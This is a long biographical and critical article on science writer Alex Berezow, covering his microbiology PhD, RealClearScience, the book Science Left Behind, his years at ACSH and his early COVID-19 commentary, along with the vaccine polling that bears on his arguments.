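# Alex Berezow: from microbiology to science editing, and what Berezow has written about artificial intelligence

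## From a microbiology PhD to founding RealClearScience

Alex Berezow is an American science writer and editor who trained as a microbiologist. He comes from southern Illinois and earned a PhD from the University of Washington in 2010, according to his publisher's biography, Hachette Book Group's *Alex Berezow*. The same year he became founding editor of RealClearScience, a website of science news and commentary. In 2012 he and Hank Campbell, founder of the website Science 2.0, published *Science Left Behind*, a book about hostility to science on the political left. Around 2016 he joined the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), a US non-profit that writes against what it regards as unfounded health scares, and served as its vice president of scientific communications. He then edited two online publications under common ownership, Big Think, which covers ideas, and Freethink, which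 covers technology and the future. He rose to executive editor of both, but his author page, Big Think's *Alex Berezow*, now lists him as a former executive editor of each.

### The doctoral research

Berezow's doctorate concerned lipopolysaccharide (LPS), a large molecule on the outer surface of many bacteria. Its innermost part, lipid A, anchors the molecule in the bacterial membrane. Lipid A consists of two joined sugars with phosphate groups and several fatty tails called acyl chains. Human cells detect it with a receptor named Toll-like receptor 4 (TLR4). When lipid A binds to TLR4 and a partner protein, signals inside the cell cause it to produce cytokines, the messenger proteins of inflammation (Cochet and Peri, 2017, *The Role of Carbohydrates in the Lipopolysaccharide (LPS)/Toll-Like Receptor 4 (TLR4) Signalling*). Lipid A is therefore one of the body's main cues that bacteria are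 present, and small changes in its chemistry can alter how strongly the body reacts.

The entry *Alex B. Berezow, Ph.D* in Neurotree, an online database of academic lineages, lists Richard Darveau as his adviser. It gives his dissertation subject as the structure and immune potency of lipid A from *Bacteroides*, a group of gut bacteria. The group includes *B. thetaiotaomicron*, which helps the intestine develop properly, and *B. fragilis*, which can cause sepsis and abdominal abscesses.

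The first paper, *The structurally similar, penta-acylated lipopolysaccharides of Porphyromonas gingivalis and Bacteroides* (2009), compared these two with *Porphyromonas gingivalis*, a mouth bacterium associated with gum disease. Under certain conditions *P. gingivalis* makes a lipid A much like that of *Bacteroides*, with five acyl chains and one phosphate. Yet its LPS was 100 to 1,000 times weaker at stimulating endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. Berezow, Ernst, Coats and colleagues looked for the structural reason.

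Berezow and colleagues used two standard methods. In MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry, a laser knocks molecules off a surface, and the time they take to fly down a tube gives their mass. Gas chromatography separates the fatty acids for identification. The lipid A from each bacterium was a mixture of closely related molecules with different fatty acids, which appeared in the mass readings as clusters of peaks. The researchers concluded that slight differences in mass and fatty acid content could account for the gap in potency, though the mixture made it hard to match a particular structure to a particular effect. They also showed that the gap depended on TLR4.

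The paper located the difference but did not fully explain it. *The lipid A phosphate position determines differential host Toll-like receptor 4 responses* (2011), a follow-up by Coats, Berezow, To and colleagues, offered a better explanation. The position of the single phosphate mattered most. *B. thetaiotaomicron* carries it at one end of the sugar pair (the 1 position) and stimulates TLR4, while *P. gingivalis* carries it at the other end (the 4′ position) and largely evades the receptor. The team also tested LPS from *E. coli* engineered to carry the phosphate in either place, and the 1-phosphate version was again more stimulating. They proposed that the phosphate's position helps make *B. thetaiotaomicron* a harmless resident and *P. gingivalis* a pathogen.

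*Lipopolysaccharides from Commensal and Opportunistic Bacteria*, a 2015 paper on sponge bacteria, cites the finding that phosphate position may influence inflammation. "Potent" is relative, however. *Bacteroides* LPS activates TLR4 about a hundred times less than the six- or seven-chained LPS of bacteria such as *E. coli*, according to a 2025 review, *Commensal bacterial glycosylation at the interface of host–bacteria interactions*.

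### Leaving the laboratory

Berezow gave the fullest explanation of why he left research a decade later, in *How I Became a Junk Science Debunker* (Berezow, 2020), a career essay that the journal *Science* first accepted and then turned down. He recalled wanting since high school to spend his career working with dangerous microbes, an ambition he gradually lost in graduate school. He was clumsier at the bench than he had expected, took failed experiments personally, and tired of studying the same molecule every day. His first paper took four years, and publishing it left him demotivated, because so much failed work had gone into one article and the reward was the chance to start another. He decided that he loved learning about science but not doing it. He stayed two more years to finish his PhD and spent the second looking into other careers.

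Berezow had given a similar account in a 2012 interview, *What Ron Paul and Libertarians Share in Common With Scientists*, when English asked why he had chosen journalism over an academic career. He said the realization came about two-thirds of the way through graduate school, which is the four-year mark of a six-year degree. He gave extreme specialization as a reason then too. The "another 2 years" is probably a round number, since the 2009 paper, the earliest that Neurotree lists, appeared online in May of that year and the degree followed in 2010.

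### Starting RealClearScience

As a student, Berezow often read RealClearPolitics, a website that selects and links to political news and analysis from other outlets, sometimes alongside its own articles. According to the essay, he contacted one of the founders without an introduction and proposed a sister site that would do the same for science. To his astonishment, the founder hired him. The site was running by the US midterm elections of November 2010. At that time, Berezow introduced himself on the website of *The American Spectator*, a conservative magazine, as the editor of "a new sister site of RealClearPolitics" and invited readers to look at it while they waited for results.

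The job involved choosing outside articles to feature and writing original ones. In *Real Clear Science*, a profile for a website that rates media bias, Van Zandt (2016) found that most of the site's news came from outside outlets such as the BBC, Ars Technica and *Nature*, and rated the site "pro-science" because of those sources. That rating reflects the selection of articles more than the opinion pieces Berezow and colleagues wrote.

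Readers expected Berezow to have answers on everything from astrophysics to zoology. He admitted that his microbiology degree did not supply them, and he spent much of his time learning other fields. He later told an interviewer from Orbiter that journalists without a background in science should not write about it at all. That view fits poorly with his own experience, because a microbiologist writing about black holes is also working outside his training, although he may have a better sense of how to read a paper. His doctorate did not win over hostile readers. When he defended vaccines, some accused him of being paid by the drug industry, and others distrusted him as an "egghead".

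Berezow also worked for RealClearWorld, a site in the same family that covers international affairs. *Alex Berezow*, a biography from his later employer Geopolitical Futures, describes him as RealClearWorld's assistant editor, specializing in Europe. It is unclear which job came first, because the biography gives no dates and the 2020 essay goes from graduate school to RealClearScience without mentioning the RealClearWorld job.

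### "Junk science" and the claim to put data first

Much of the site's original writing criticized "junk science", a term Berezow and ACSH use for claims presented as scientific without adequate evidence. Reference works often define it more narrowly. EBSCO's *Pseudoscience and junk science* reserves it mainly for the misuse of scientific data to serve an agenda, as when tobacco companies cast doubt on the harm of smoking, and defines pseudoscience as the rejection of established science in favour of theories that no evidence can overturn. RealClearScience never distinguished between the two. Its yearly list of the worst cases continued after Berezow left, and the introduction to *The Biggest Junk Science of 2023* uses the two terms interchangeably.

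The 2013 list applied the junk science label even more loosely, putting in fifth place a vote by residents of Portland, Oregon, against adding fluoride to their water. *Real Clear Science Ranks Portland's Fluoride Vote Among 2013's Top 10*, a report in the local newspaper Willamette Week, noted that this set Portland beside Bigfoot DNA and documentaries about mermaids. A claim that fluoridated water is poisonous could be junk science, but people may vote against fluoride because they dislike having the city medicate them, whatever they believe about its effect on teeth.

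In November 2014, after readers kept asking which side the site was on, Berezow (2014) replied in *Is RealClearScience Conservative or Liberal?* that it was on neither, and that it put data first and ideology "preferably, dead last". He noted that the three editors agreed almost completely on scientific controversies, although two had voted for Obama in 2008 and two for Romney in 2012. He also listed complaints from both directions. Readers had called the site conservative for reporting that marijuana may affect brain structure, although all three editors favoured legalization, and liberal for suggesting that making guns harder to get would lower the suicide rate. The site had also defended genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and had supported a carbon tax while ranking climate change well below poverty and infectious disease.

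The list shows that the site followed neither party's line, but not that its positions came from data. Measurements can establish how much the planet is warming, but whether warming matters less than malaria also depends on how one weighs present deaths against future ones, and a carbon tax is a choice among policies. Attacks from both sides are also weak evidence, since a site can make errors that favor conservatives on one issue and liberals on another. Two of Berezow's signed articles, both republished by Big Think, better show how he handled questions that were only partly scientific.

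### Keeping the smallpox virus

In May 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) was due to decide whether to destroy the last known stocks of the smallpox virus. Smithsonian Magazine's *Should We Destroy Our Last Living Samples of the Virus* reported that two laboratories held them, one in the United States and one in Russia. Berezow opposed destroying them in *Why We Shouldn't Completely Destroy Smallpox*, which opens with a grandfather who kept odd things, including a defused hand grenade, in the trunk of his car "just in case".

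He gave four reasons. First, the world would have to take Russia's word that it had destroyed its smallpox stock, and the Soviet Union had expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Second, nobody knows what became of the Soviet weapons, and vials or unemployed scientists may have ended up in countries such as Iran. Third, live virus might survive in old human tissue, such as that of corpses in permafrost. A suspected smallpox scab had turned up in a museum in 2011, though it proved not to be smallpox. Finally, scientists still had research to do on why the virus infects only humans and on better diagnostics and vaccines.

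Berezow's first three reasons all make the same point, that smallpox could return from somewhere other than the two official freezers. If so, destroying the official stocks would not end the danger, but that does not show that keeping them helps. Berezow needed his fourth reason to show that, and D. A. Henderson, who had directed the WHO's eradication campaign, disagreed with it. Henderson told Oberlin Alumni Magazine that nobody needs the smallpox virus to make smallpox vaccine. Manufacturers use vaccinia, a different virus, and would do so again in an outbreak.

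Inger Damon, lead author of the journal article on which Berezow drew, offered a reply to Henderson. In remarks reproduced in Outside the Beltway's *Should We Destroy The Smallpox Virus, Or Save It?*, Damon said that researchers need the live virus for testing and had used it to find drug compounds and to check a vaccine with fewer side effects. That use is real, but narrower than "just in case we need it". Berezow quoted Damon without telling readers that Damon also led the poxvirus branch at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American laboratory that holds the stock.

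The article's larger gap is that Berezow did not mention the risk of accidents at the approved laboratories or theft from them. The last case of smallpox, in 1978, followed an escape from a laboratory, according to a post on UBC Blogs. Luduena had raised the risk of theft by terrorists in *Destroy Smallpox Stocks*, a letter to *The Scientist*, two decades before Berezow's article. Berezow's case may still be right, and the blogger at Outside the Beltway found it the stronger one while conceding the worry about security. One commenter there thought the dispute was largely moot because scientists had already sequenced the virus and could rebuild it. This weakens the case for keeping the vials as much as it weakens the hope that destroying them would make anyone safe.

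### Patents on genes

RealClearScience published the gene patent article in June 2013, alongside another that disagreed with it. Myriad Genetics had patented the DNA sequences of BRCA1 and BRCA2, genes in which some variants raise the risk of breast cancer, and had used the patents to keep competitors from offering their own tests. On 13 June the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a gene is a product of nature and that isolating it from the surrounding DNA does not make it patentable. The Court allowed patents on complementary DNA (cDNA).

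The distinction rests on how cells read genes. Genes contain stretches called introns that do not code for protein. The cell copies a gene into RNA and cuts out the introns, leaving messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making the protein. Scientists make cDNA in the laboratory by copying messenger RNA back into DNA. In *Court's Gene Patent Decision Not Based on Biology*, Berezow welcomed the first half of the ruling and rejected the second. He argued that although the cDNA molecule may not occur in nature, the information in it does, in the messenger RNA in every cell. He compared this to mining, where a company that extracts a pure metal from ore cannot patent the metal. He would have allowed patents only on substantial changes that yield a sequence not known in nature, such as deliberate mutations or fused genes.

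The Court, by contrast, reasoned that a technician who makes cDNA "unquestionably creates something new", as Above the Law's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Gene Patents* (2013) reported. The geneticist Ricki Lewis took the same view in a post republished by Lev-Ari (2013). The ore analogy fits isolated genes, which the Court had already ruled unpatentable, better than it fits cDNA. A refiner removes what surrounds the metal, whereas a technician making cDNA builds a DNA molecule that the cell did not contain.

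Berezow's argument holds if the information matters rather than the molecule, and the ruling gives it some support. Its summary line, quoted in Knowledge Ecology International's *Supreme Court Unanimously Finds Isolated Human DNA is Not Patentable* (2013), denies patents on isolated genes "and the information they encode". It is hard to see why removing the introns should make the same information patentable. BioMed Central's *Myriad in the mire as SCOTUS rules against gene patents* (2013) predicted that many scientists would find the distinction puzzling, and a critic at Knight Science Journalism's *Supreme Court denies gene patents* made nearly the same objection as Berezow.

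His practical warning held up less well. Because laboratories routinely make cDNA to study genes, Berezow feared that patents on it would keep the original genes "largely off limits" and that little would change. But EFF reported that within hours of the decision, at least one company announced a BRCA test for $995, when Myriad charged roughly $4,000. A cheaper test does not prove that researchers were free to work with cDNA, but Berezow's article began with the harm caused by the monopoly on testing. Researchers did not seem to share his fear either. Nearly a week later, Perkel found in *Gene Patents Decision* that their response was almost uniformly positive.

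## "Science Left Behind" and the charge that the political left is anti-science

PublicAffairs published *Science Left Behind* in September 2012, two months before a presidential election. Berezow's co-author, Hank Campbell, had served in the US Army and been a senior executive at three physics software companies, according to the publisher's biography of him. *Hank Campbell*, a profile on his own site, dates the founding of Science 2.0 to 2006. In 2015 he became president of ACSH, shortly before Berezow joined it.

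Berezow and Campbell were answering the journalist Chris Mooney, whose *The Republican War on Science* (2005) argued that the Republican Party was attacking science on behalf of business interests and religious conservatives. The New Atlantis' *Bush-League Science* lists the main charges: distorting facts, gagging scientists, suppressing research and packing advisory committees with ideologues. Mooney's *The Republican Brain* (2012) drew on psychology to argue that conservatives tolerate uncertainty less than liberals and resist unwelcome facts more. Mooney accepted that liberals abuse science too, but thought them "almost never as guilty as the Right", a comparison Berezow and Campbell set out to overturn.

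### Who counts as a progressive, and what counts as anti-science

Berezow and Campbell sort political views by whether government should direct the economy and whether it should direct private conduct. In their scheme, libertarians want neither, liberals want only the first, conservatives want only the second, and progressives want both. In *"Team Science" Takes on Its Left-Wing Doubters*, an interview with Berezow, Garfinkle (2013) traced the scheme to a chart by David Nolan. Berezow's examples of progressive control were rules about salt, smoking and trans fats.

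*Science Left Behind* attributes four beliefs to progressives: everything natural is good, everything unnatural is bad, unchecked science will destroy us, and scientific knowledge is only relative. The book uses "anti-science" to mean that activists "misinterpret, misrepresent and abuse science" for political ends, as quoted in the Kirkus Reviews review.

The book defines progressives in a way that partly assumes its thesis. Kenneth Silber, a critic who describes himself as centre-right, pointed out in a blog review, Quicksilber's *Science Left Behind* (2012), that the book defines progressives partly by their false claims to scientific support. By that definition, someone on the left who accepts the evidence on genetically modified (GM) crops is less of a progressive, and so hardly counts against the thesis. Silber also found it odd that the book had promised a few pages earlier to demonize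 only "the loony ones".

### The cases

*Science Left Behind* opens with what it calls the "Progressive War on Spoons". According to Publishers Weekly, this was a 2007 scheme by congressional Democrats to make the Capitol greener, which included compostable cutlery for the cafeteria and wasted money.

The material on food is more substantial. Berezow told Garfinkle that a Stanford review found no significant difference in nutritional value between organic and conventional food. Another analysis found fewer pesticides in organic food, though both kinds met the government's safety limits. Organic farms also need more land for the same harvest, a point highlighted by a reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

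On GM crops, the main example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A. Berezow wrote that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children each year and that half of them die. He blamed groups such as Greenpeace for opposing the technology, and the California Democratic Party for endorsing Proposition 37, a 2012 ballot measure to require labels on GM food. Blocking a useful crop does harm, but a voter can accept that GM food is safe and still want it labeled.

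On energy, "Science Left Behind" complains that progressives reject nuclear power for its waste, fossil fuels for warming the planet, dams for harming fish and wind turbines for killing birds. It notes that turbines cause 0.006 percent of bird deaths and that domestic cats kill about 500 times as many. But different people may hold these four objections. In a later reply to a critic, Berezow complained that progressives "embrace wind and solar", which suggests that the label covers people who disagree with each other.

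A chapter on animal research attacks People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA). A reviewer in the Portland Mercury accepted this as a scientific dispute, listing the belief that animal experiments are unethical among ideas that "fly in the face of science". But experiments can't show whether it is right to harm a mouse to help a patient. Activists make a scientific error only if they also claim that such research yields nothing useful.

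Berezow and Campbell also argue that universities discourage research on sex and racial differences. They cite Lawrence Summers, the Harvard president whose faculty voted no confidence in him after he suggested that men's and women's different choices might help explain the shortage of women in science. In 2025, 31 scientists and scholars made a similar complaint about left-wing ideology in the physicist Lawrence Krauss's anthology *The War on Science*, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Matt Ridley discusses our anthology (and the wokeness of science)* (2025).

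### Precaution, policy and journalism

Much of the policy argument concerns the precautionary principle, which Berezow and Campbell take to mean that a product must be proven safe before anyone may sell it. Berezow told Garfinkle that scientists can prove a chemical causes cancer but cannot prove one is safe, because the question is too open-ended. He is right if the principle demands certainty, but regulators can instead ask whether a risk falls below a set limit. Berezow himself relied on such a limit when he dismissed worries about pesticides in food.

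Berezow supported some regulation, including the existing government checks on GM crops. He thought farmers should not give antibiotics to livestock, even to prevent disease. "Science Left Behind" asks for more basic research, more transparency and the closure of the federal centre for alternative medicine. It ends with a dozen issues for the country to debate, including the future of the space programme. In February 2013 Berezow was still undecided about gene patents, but four months later he argued firmly against patents on cDNA.

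In a chapter called "The Death of Science Journalism", the authors complain that too many science writers have become cheerleaders for progressive causes. Berezow wanted them to report science rather than politics and to fight for "Team Science" instead of "Team Red or Team Blue". The standard is reasonable, but a book about one political side's failings does not obviously meet it.

### Vaccines and party lines

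Vaccines are a good test of the thesis because whether they cause autism is a question of fact and pollsters have tracked opinion on vaccines for years. According to the Cato Institute's reviewer, the book argues that the loudest opponents of childhood vaccination are left-wing elitists rather than religious conservatives.

Berezow mostly cited prominent people and outlets, such as the comedian Bill Maher, the Huffington Post, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose 2005 article linked vaccines to autism. Local vaccination data also gave the idea some support. KPBS's *Refusing Flu Shots?* (2009) reported that nearly 20 percent of families on Vashon Island, near Seattle, were not vaccinating their children. At a charter school near Marina del Rey, California, 40 percent of the 2008 kindergarten class had vaccine exemptions.

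In a later article on Science 2.0, Campbell reported that Berezow had used a federal map of exemption rates to show that four of the five states with the highest rates were solidly Democratic, with Oregon first. State figures don't identify which parents in Oregon claimed the exemptions, and they also depend on how easily each state grants them. Campbell acknowledged that Maryland, which he called the most Democratic state on the US mainland, had a rate of only 1 percent. He said the problem was progressives, a subculture within the party, and not Democrats in general.

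Surveys of individuals found little difference between the parties on vaccines. In February 2015, the Pew Research Center found Republicans slightly more likely than Democrats to call the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine safe, according to Hot Air's *Republicans slightly more likely than Democrats to say measles vaccine is safe* (2015). A 2016 Pew survey also found that the parties held roughly the same views of the vaccine's benefits and risks, according to report text that Brewminate reposted.

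The parties' views then diverged. *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pula, 2025) reports Pew's survey of 5,111 adults from 20 to 26 October 2025 and compares it with earlier rounds. The table shows the percentage who said healthy children should have to get the MMR vaccine to attend public school. Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

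| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 82 | 79 | 83 |
| October 2019 | 82 | 79 | 86 |
| March 2023 | 70 | 57 | 85 |
| October 2025 | 69 | 52 | 86 |

People can oppose a school vaccine requirement without rejecting science. Yam told The 19th (2025) that Republicans mainly object to being told what to do. In 2025, 78 percent of Republicans still said the MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks. But that share was down from 91 percent in 2016, compared with 92 percent of Democrats in 2025. In a separate YouGov survey, 34 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats thought it definitely or probably true that vaccines have been shown to cause autism.

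Surveys from 2026 show the same divide. In April, Harvard researchers found that 65 percent of Republicans and 18 percent of Democrats wanted fewer vaccines on the childhood schedule, according to EMARKETER's *Childhood vaccine doubts increase among US consumers*. The gap depends on the question asked. In October, KFF (2026), a health policy research group, found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines in both parties. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026), published by Gallup in late November, reported that over seven in ten Americans supported childhood vaccination. Attitudes were still less favorable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans.

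The later shift weakens Berezow and Campbell's explanation, though it does not prove that they were wrong about 2012. If reverence for nature were the main source of vaccine refusal, doubts should have grown most on the left. Campbell's reply about a subculture is partly persuasive, because party averages can hide a small group with high refusal rates. But it also limits the criticism to some neighbourhoods and schools rather than the left as a whole.

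### Reviews and Berezow's reply

Harriet Hall, a retired family physician, recommended the book to readers of Science-Based Medicine, a site that criticizes alternative medicine. Hall thought the four progressive beliefs closely resembled the thinking behind alternative medicine and called the vaccine chapter "pure music". Hall also warned that readers might disagree with how the authors selected their facts.

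Wray Herbert was much harsher in *Red Science, Blue Science*, a Pacific Standard review of the book and *The Republican Brain*. He called *Science Left Behind* "small-minded" and "snarky". Herbert granted that people on the left sometimes distort science, but he found most of the behavior in the book merely silly, such as running barefoot or shopping at health-food stores. He objected that people who shop at Whole Foods are not necessarily those who leave their children unvaccinated. He also noted that vaccine fears had spread on the right, citing the Republican presidential candidate Michele Bachmann.

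Berezow answered in Pacific Standard's *Modern Science Writers Leave Science Behind*. He attributed the review to Herbert's displeasure at a book that criticized writers like him, and said that scientists had debunked Mooney's use of neuroscience. By repeating his arguments about vaccines, fluoride, GM food and energy, he showed that the book covers more than shopping habits, but he did not answer Herbert's objection that it treats separate groups as one. Berezow and Herbert were closer on vaccines than the exchange suggests. Berezow told Garfinkle that the anti-vaccine movement appears at "both ends of the political spectrum", and gave Bachmann as an example.

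### As bad as the right, or worse?

Berezow and Campbell made claims of very different strength. In *New Scientist* they wrote that progressives "can be just as bad" as conservatives, according to MercatorNet's *Which side will atheists choose in the war on science?*. But they also called progressivism "the most pressing problem for science" there. *Is progressivism the biggest threat to science?*, on the Uehiro Centre's Oxford ethics blog, replied that anyone who wanted to make that case should look for data. The book makes the strongest claim: "If conservatives have declared a war on science, then progressives have declared Armageddon." Yet it is a poor basis for deciding which side is worse, because its introduction sets the conservative cases aside as already well known, according to *Not Even Wrong about Science and Politics* (2013), a hostile essay review.

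Some people on the left clearly reject scientific findings. Michael Shermer, then a *Scientific American* columnist, defended the book in the magazine article *The Liberals' War on Science* by citing a 2012 Gallup poll in which 41 percent of Democrats said God had created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years. The figure for Republicans was 58 percent. In a 2011 survey that Shermer also cited, 81 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans believed the Earth was warming. These results show that the left is not alone in accepting science, but they count against the claim that it is as anti-scientific as the right. Opposition to GM food does little to change that comparison, since The NESS, a sceptics' site, describes it as bipartisan.

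As a stricter comparison, Silber asked for an important issue on which progressives, including their leaders, had rejected the scientific consensus and turned that rejection into policy, as he thought conservatives had done on climate change. He found none in the book. Berezow conceded to Garfinkle that anti-science Republicans outnumbered anti-science Democrats among prominent politicians, but argued that other people matter too, because ideas that spread through the culture "can become policy".

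Kennedy's career has since supported that argument, though not in the way Berezow expected. In 2013 Berezow named him as a leading anti-vaccine figure on the left. Kennedy became health secretary under Republican president Donald Trump in 2025. In 2026 Trump signed an executive order that, according to KFF, called for splitting the MMR vaccine into three shots.

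## At the American Council on Science and Health

Elizabeth Whelan, a public-health scientist trained at Harvard, founded ACSH in 1978 as a counterweight to environmental groups and Ralph Nader's consumer movement. Whelan died in September 2014. Campbell became ACSH's second president in June 2015 and was running it when Berezow arrived eleven months later.

ACSH hired Berezow as senior fellow of biomedical science in May 2016 and promoted him to vice president of scientific communications in December 2018, according to his staff page, *Alex Berezow, PhD*. Campbell left the same month, according to U.S. Right to Know, a group that investigates the food and chemical industries and is one of ACSH's harshest critics. Thom Golab, who had spent most of his career as a fundraiser, became president in August 2019. Berezow announced his departure in *A Farewell to ACSH*, which ACSH's list of his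 articles dates to 16 March 2021. The site published eight more pieces under his name between April and June 2024.

### Nearly 900 articles and two short books

ACSH's *All articles by Alex Berezow, PhD* lists nearly 900 titles over 36 pages. Almost all date from his 58 months on the staff, about 15 a month. In the first two months he covered the chemistry of parmesan, lethal herbal remedies, government interference with Facebook and the difficulty of learning Polish. The pace suited him. In *The Not-So-Charmed Life of a Junk Science Debunker*, Berezow (2019) recalled discovering in graduate school that he needed "quick hits", small daily successes, to stay motivated. But the pace left little time for original reporting, and many of the articles respond to something another outlet had published.

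ACSH launched Berezow's *Little Black Book of Junk Science* at the National Press Club in Washington on 29 June 2017. In ACSH's announcement, also titled *Little Black Book of Junk Science* (2017), Berezow described the book as a pocket-sized reference for non-experts. It has 193 entries, and ACSH offered it as a free download. The launch panel included Angela Logomasini of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank whose founder sat on ACSH's board. The physicist Ethan Siegel reviewed the book favorably on Forbes, according to ACSH's *Neil Tyson And Geoffrey Kabat Lumped Into A Conspiracy Tale*.

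*The Next Plague and How Science Will Stop It* followed in May 2018. Berezow, Campbell and colleagues (2018) assess how likely each type of pathogen is to cause the next plague and how to prevent it, covering viruses, bacteria, fungi, parasites and prions (misfolded proteins that spread by making other proteins misfold). They reproduce a WHO list of nine worrying groups of viruses, with coronaviruses third, but consider a virulent strain of influenza the most likely threat. They also claim that parasitic worms are already the world's greatest plague, infecting more than 1.5 billion people and killing perhaps 500,000 a year.

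The epilogue gives five reasons for hope: awareness, vaccination, wealth, philanthropy and biotechnology. The authors add that none is "foolproof insurance". COVID-19 arrived less than two years later. The book's confidence in vaccine makers proved justified, but the global surveillance it praised did not contain the virus. ACSH later issued a second edition with a preface on COVID-19.

### The first weeks of the pandemic

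On 31 January 2020, the day after the WHO declared an international emergency, Berezow (2020) published *Coronavirus in the U.S.*, a set of questions and answers. Asked whether the new virus was worse than flu, he replied, "No, not even close." He wrote that the virus "probably won't go far" in the United States, because airports were screening passengers and American hospitals were good at handling such outbreaks.

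Berezow knew that the coronavirus was more dangerous than flu to anyone who caught it. He put the death rate among known cases at 2.2 percent, at least 20 times that of flu, and rightly warned that counting the missed mild cases would lower the figure. He based his argument on total numbers, since flu had already infected at least 15 million Americans that season and killed between 8,200 and 20,000, while there were about 9,800 known coronavirus cases worldwide.

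But a total is a poor measure of the threat from a new virus that is still spreading. At the death rate Berezow gave, 15 million infections would have meant 330,000 deaths. Even at a quarter of that rate, the toll would have been about 80,000, four times his highest figure for flu. His comparison with flu therefore depended on his forecast that the virus would not spread far, which he supported mainly by noting that Ebola had not. Ebola spreads through direct contact with body fluids, whereas Berezow himself described the coronavirus as spreading like other respiratory viruses. In March 2020, *Meet the climate science deniers who downplayed COVID-19 risks* (Kelly, 2020) singled out Berezow's article.

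Berezow also wrote about the pandemic for Geopolitical Futures, the analysis service led by George Friedman, where he covered the effect of science and public health on international politics. In *How Dangerous Is the Wuhan Coronavirus?* (Berezow, 2020), published on 17 February, he explained the two numbers that matter most in judging an outbreak. One is R0, the average number of people each infected person infects. The disease spreads if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The other is the case-fatality rate, the share of known cases that end in death. He noted that both are hard to measure and wrote that the future of the virus was "not knowable".

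Berezow was less careful about policy. He called many containment efforts "disproportionate to the threat" and said the most serious danger to the world economy was overreaction, not the virus. He also wrote that free societies could not quarantine whole cities. Within weeks, Italy locked down, and other European democracies soon followed.

ACSH republished the article the next day as *How Dangerous Is Wuhan Coronavirus?*, with a summary line calling influenza "far deadlier". In the article, Berezow called the coronavirus "deadlier than seasonal flu" for those infected and said only that flu killed more people in total. A reader who saw only the summary would have misjudged the risk from catching the coronavirus. His later titles for Geopolitical Futures include *Is It Even Possible to Contain COVID-19?*, whose summary line calls mitigation "the only viable option".

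### The "ticking time bomb" article

In January 2021, people were asking whether B.1.1.7, a new variant first identified in Britain, would make the American epidemic much worse. *The Atlantic* had called it a "ticking time bomb". Berezow (2021) replied on 8 January in *Is the New, More Contagious COVID Strain a 'Ticking Time Bomb'?* As was typical of him, he took an alarming claim from a prominent outlet, compared it with a textbook principle and a precedent, and told readers how worried to be. He concluded that nobody yet knew how dangerous the variant was, and that vigilance and social distancing made sense but panic did not.

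Early in 2020, a more infectious "G strain" of the virus had replaced the original "D strain", and Europe still brought infections down for a time through lockdowns and distancing. Berezow took this as a precedent and concluded that people could contain a more contagious virus if they followed the rules. This was a fair use of evidence, though it fits poorly with his claim eleven months earlier about what free societies could do. It also falls short of proving his conclusion, because measures that barely hold one strain in check may fail against one that spreads 50 percent faster.

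The textbook principle was that epidemics follow an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially only for a while before leveling off as people change their behavior and the virus runs out of people to infect. Berezow thought vaccination would flatten the curve sooner, and pointed out that *The Atlantic* itself expected 50 to 100 million Americans to have had the vaccine as early as March.

*The Atlantic* had relied on an example from the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, which Hot Air's *The mutated virus is a ticking time bomb* (2021) reprinted. Suppose there are 10,000 active infections, each person infects 1.1 others on average, and 0.8 percent of infections are fatal. About 129 people would die in a month, which corresponds to five rounds of infection (10,000 × 1.1⁵ × 0.008). If the virus became 50 percent deadlier, the figure would rise to 193. If it instead became 50 percent more contagious,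 1.1 would become 1.65 and about 978 people would die.

Berezow agreed that a more contagious virus would kill more people, but he did not address this example, and the S-shaped curve does not refute it. Growth can stay nearly exponential for a month and do great damage in that time. The curve also flattens later for a more contagious virus. In the simplest model, new infections start to fall once a share of the population equal to 1 − 1/R0 is immune, which is 60 percent if R0 is 2.5 and 73 percent if it is 3.75.

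The variant did spread as *The Atlantic* had feared. ASCP's *CDC Warns Of Potential COVID-19 Surge* (2021) reports that a week after Berezow's article, federal health officials projected that the variant would become the country's main source of infection. In *Variants Could Cause A Rapid Rise In Covid-19 Cases*, the biologist William Haseltine described a study that found it was 35 to 45 percent more transmissible and that its share of American cases was doubling in a little over a week. By early April, the CDC's director called it the country's most common strain.

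But the national disaster did not come. Haseltine's *It's Time To Recalibrate* reports that the United States had about 180,000 new cases and 2,000 to 4,000 deaths a day around the turn of the year. The CDC's weekly average peaked that spring at roughly 70,000 cases a day in mid-April, then fell steadily into June. Michigan was an exception. Konner, an anthropologist who blogged about the pandemic, quoted the filmmaker Michael Moore pleading for extra vaccine in April because the state's cases had doubled, tripled and then quadrupled.

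Berezow's forecast held up better than his argument for it. Vaccination probably helped, as he had predicted, but so did immunity from earlier infection. In February he had written about a CDC estimate of 83 million infections, a quarter of the population. Those who raised the alarm were not clearly wrong either. They warned of what could happen without faster vaccination and continued precautions, and the country had both to some degree.

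### Industry money

Reporters have questioned ACSH's funding since long before Berezow worked there. According to *Alex Berezow Hates Science, Is a Menace to Public Health*, a hostile article in The Disinformation Chronicle, Howard Kurtz wrote in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 1990 that more than half of the funding came from corporations or their foundations. ACSH reportedly stopped naming its corporate donors in the early 1990s.

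In October 2013, the magazine Mother Jones published internal ACSH financial documents, which are the most detailed evidence of its corporate funding. Corporations and large private foundations had supplied 58 percent of donations between 1 July and 20 December 2012. The donors included Coca-Cola ($50,000), Bayer CropScience ($30,000), the tobacco company Altria ($25,000), the pesticide maker Syngenta ($22,500) and Chevron ($18,500). ACSH also expected $338,200 from tobacco companies over the year to June 2013, when it was promoting e-cigarettes as a safer alternative to smoking.

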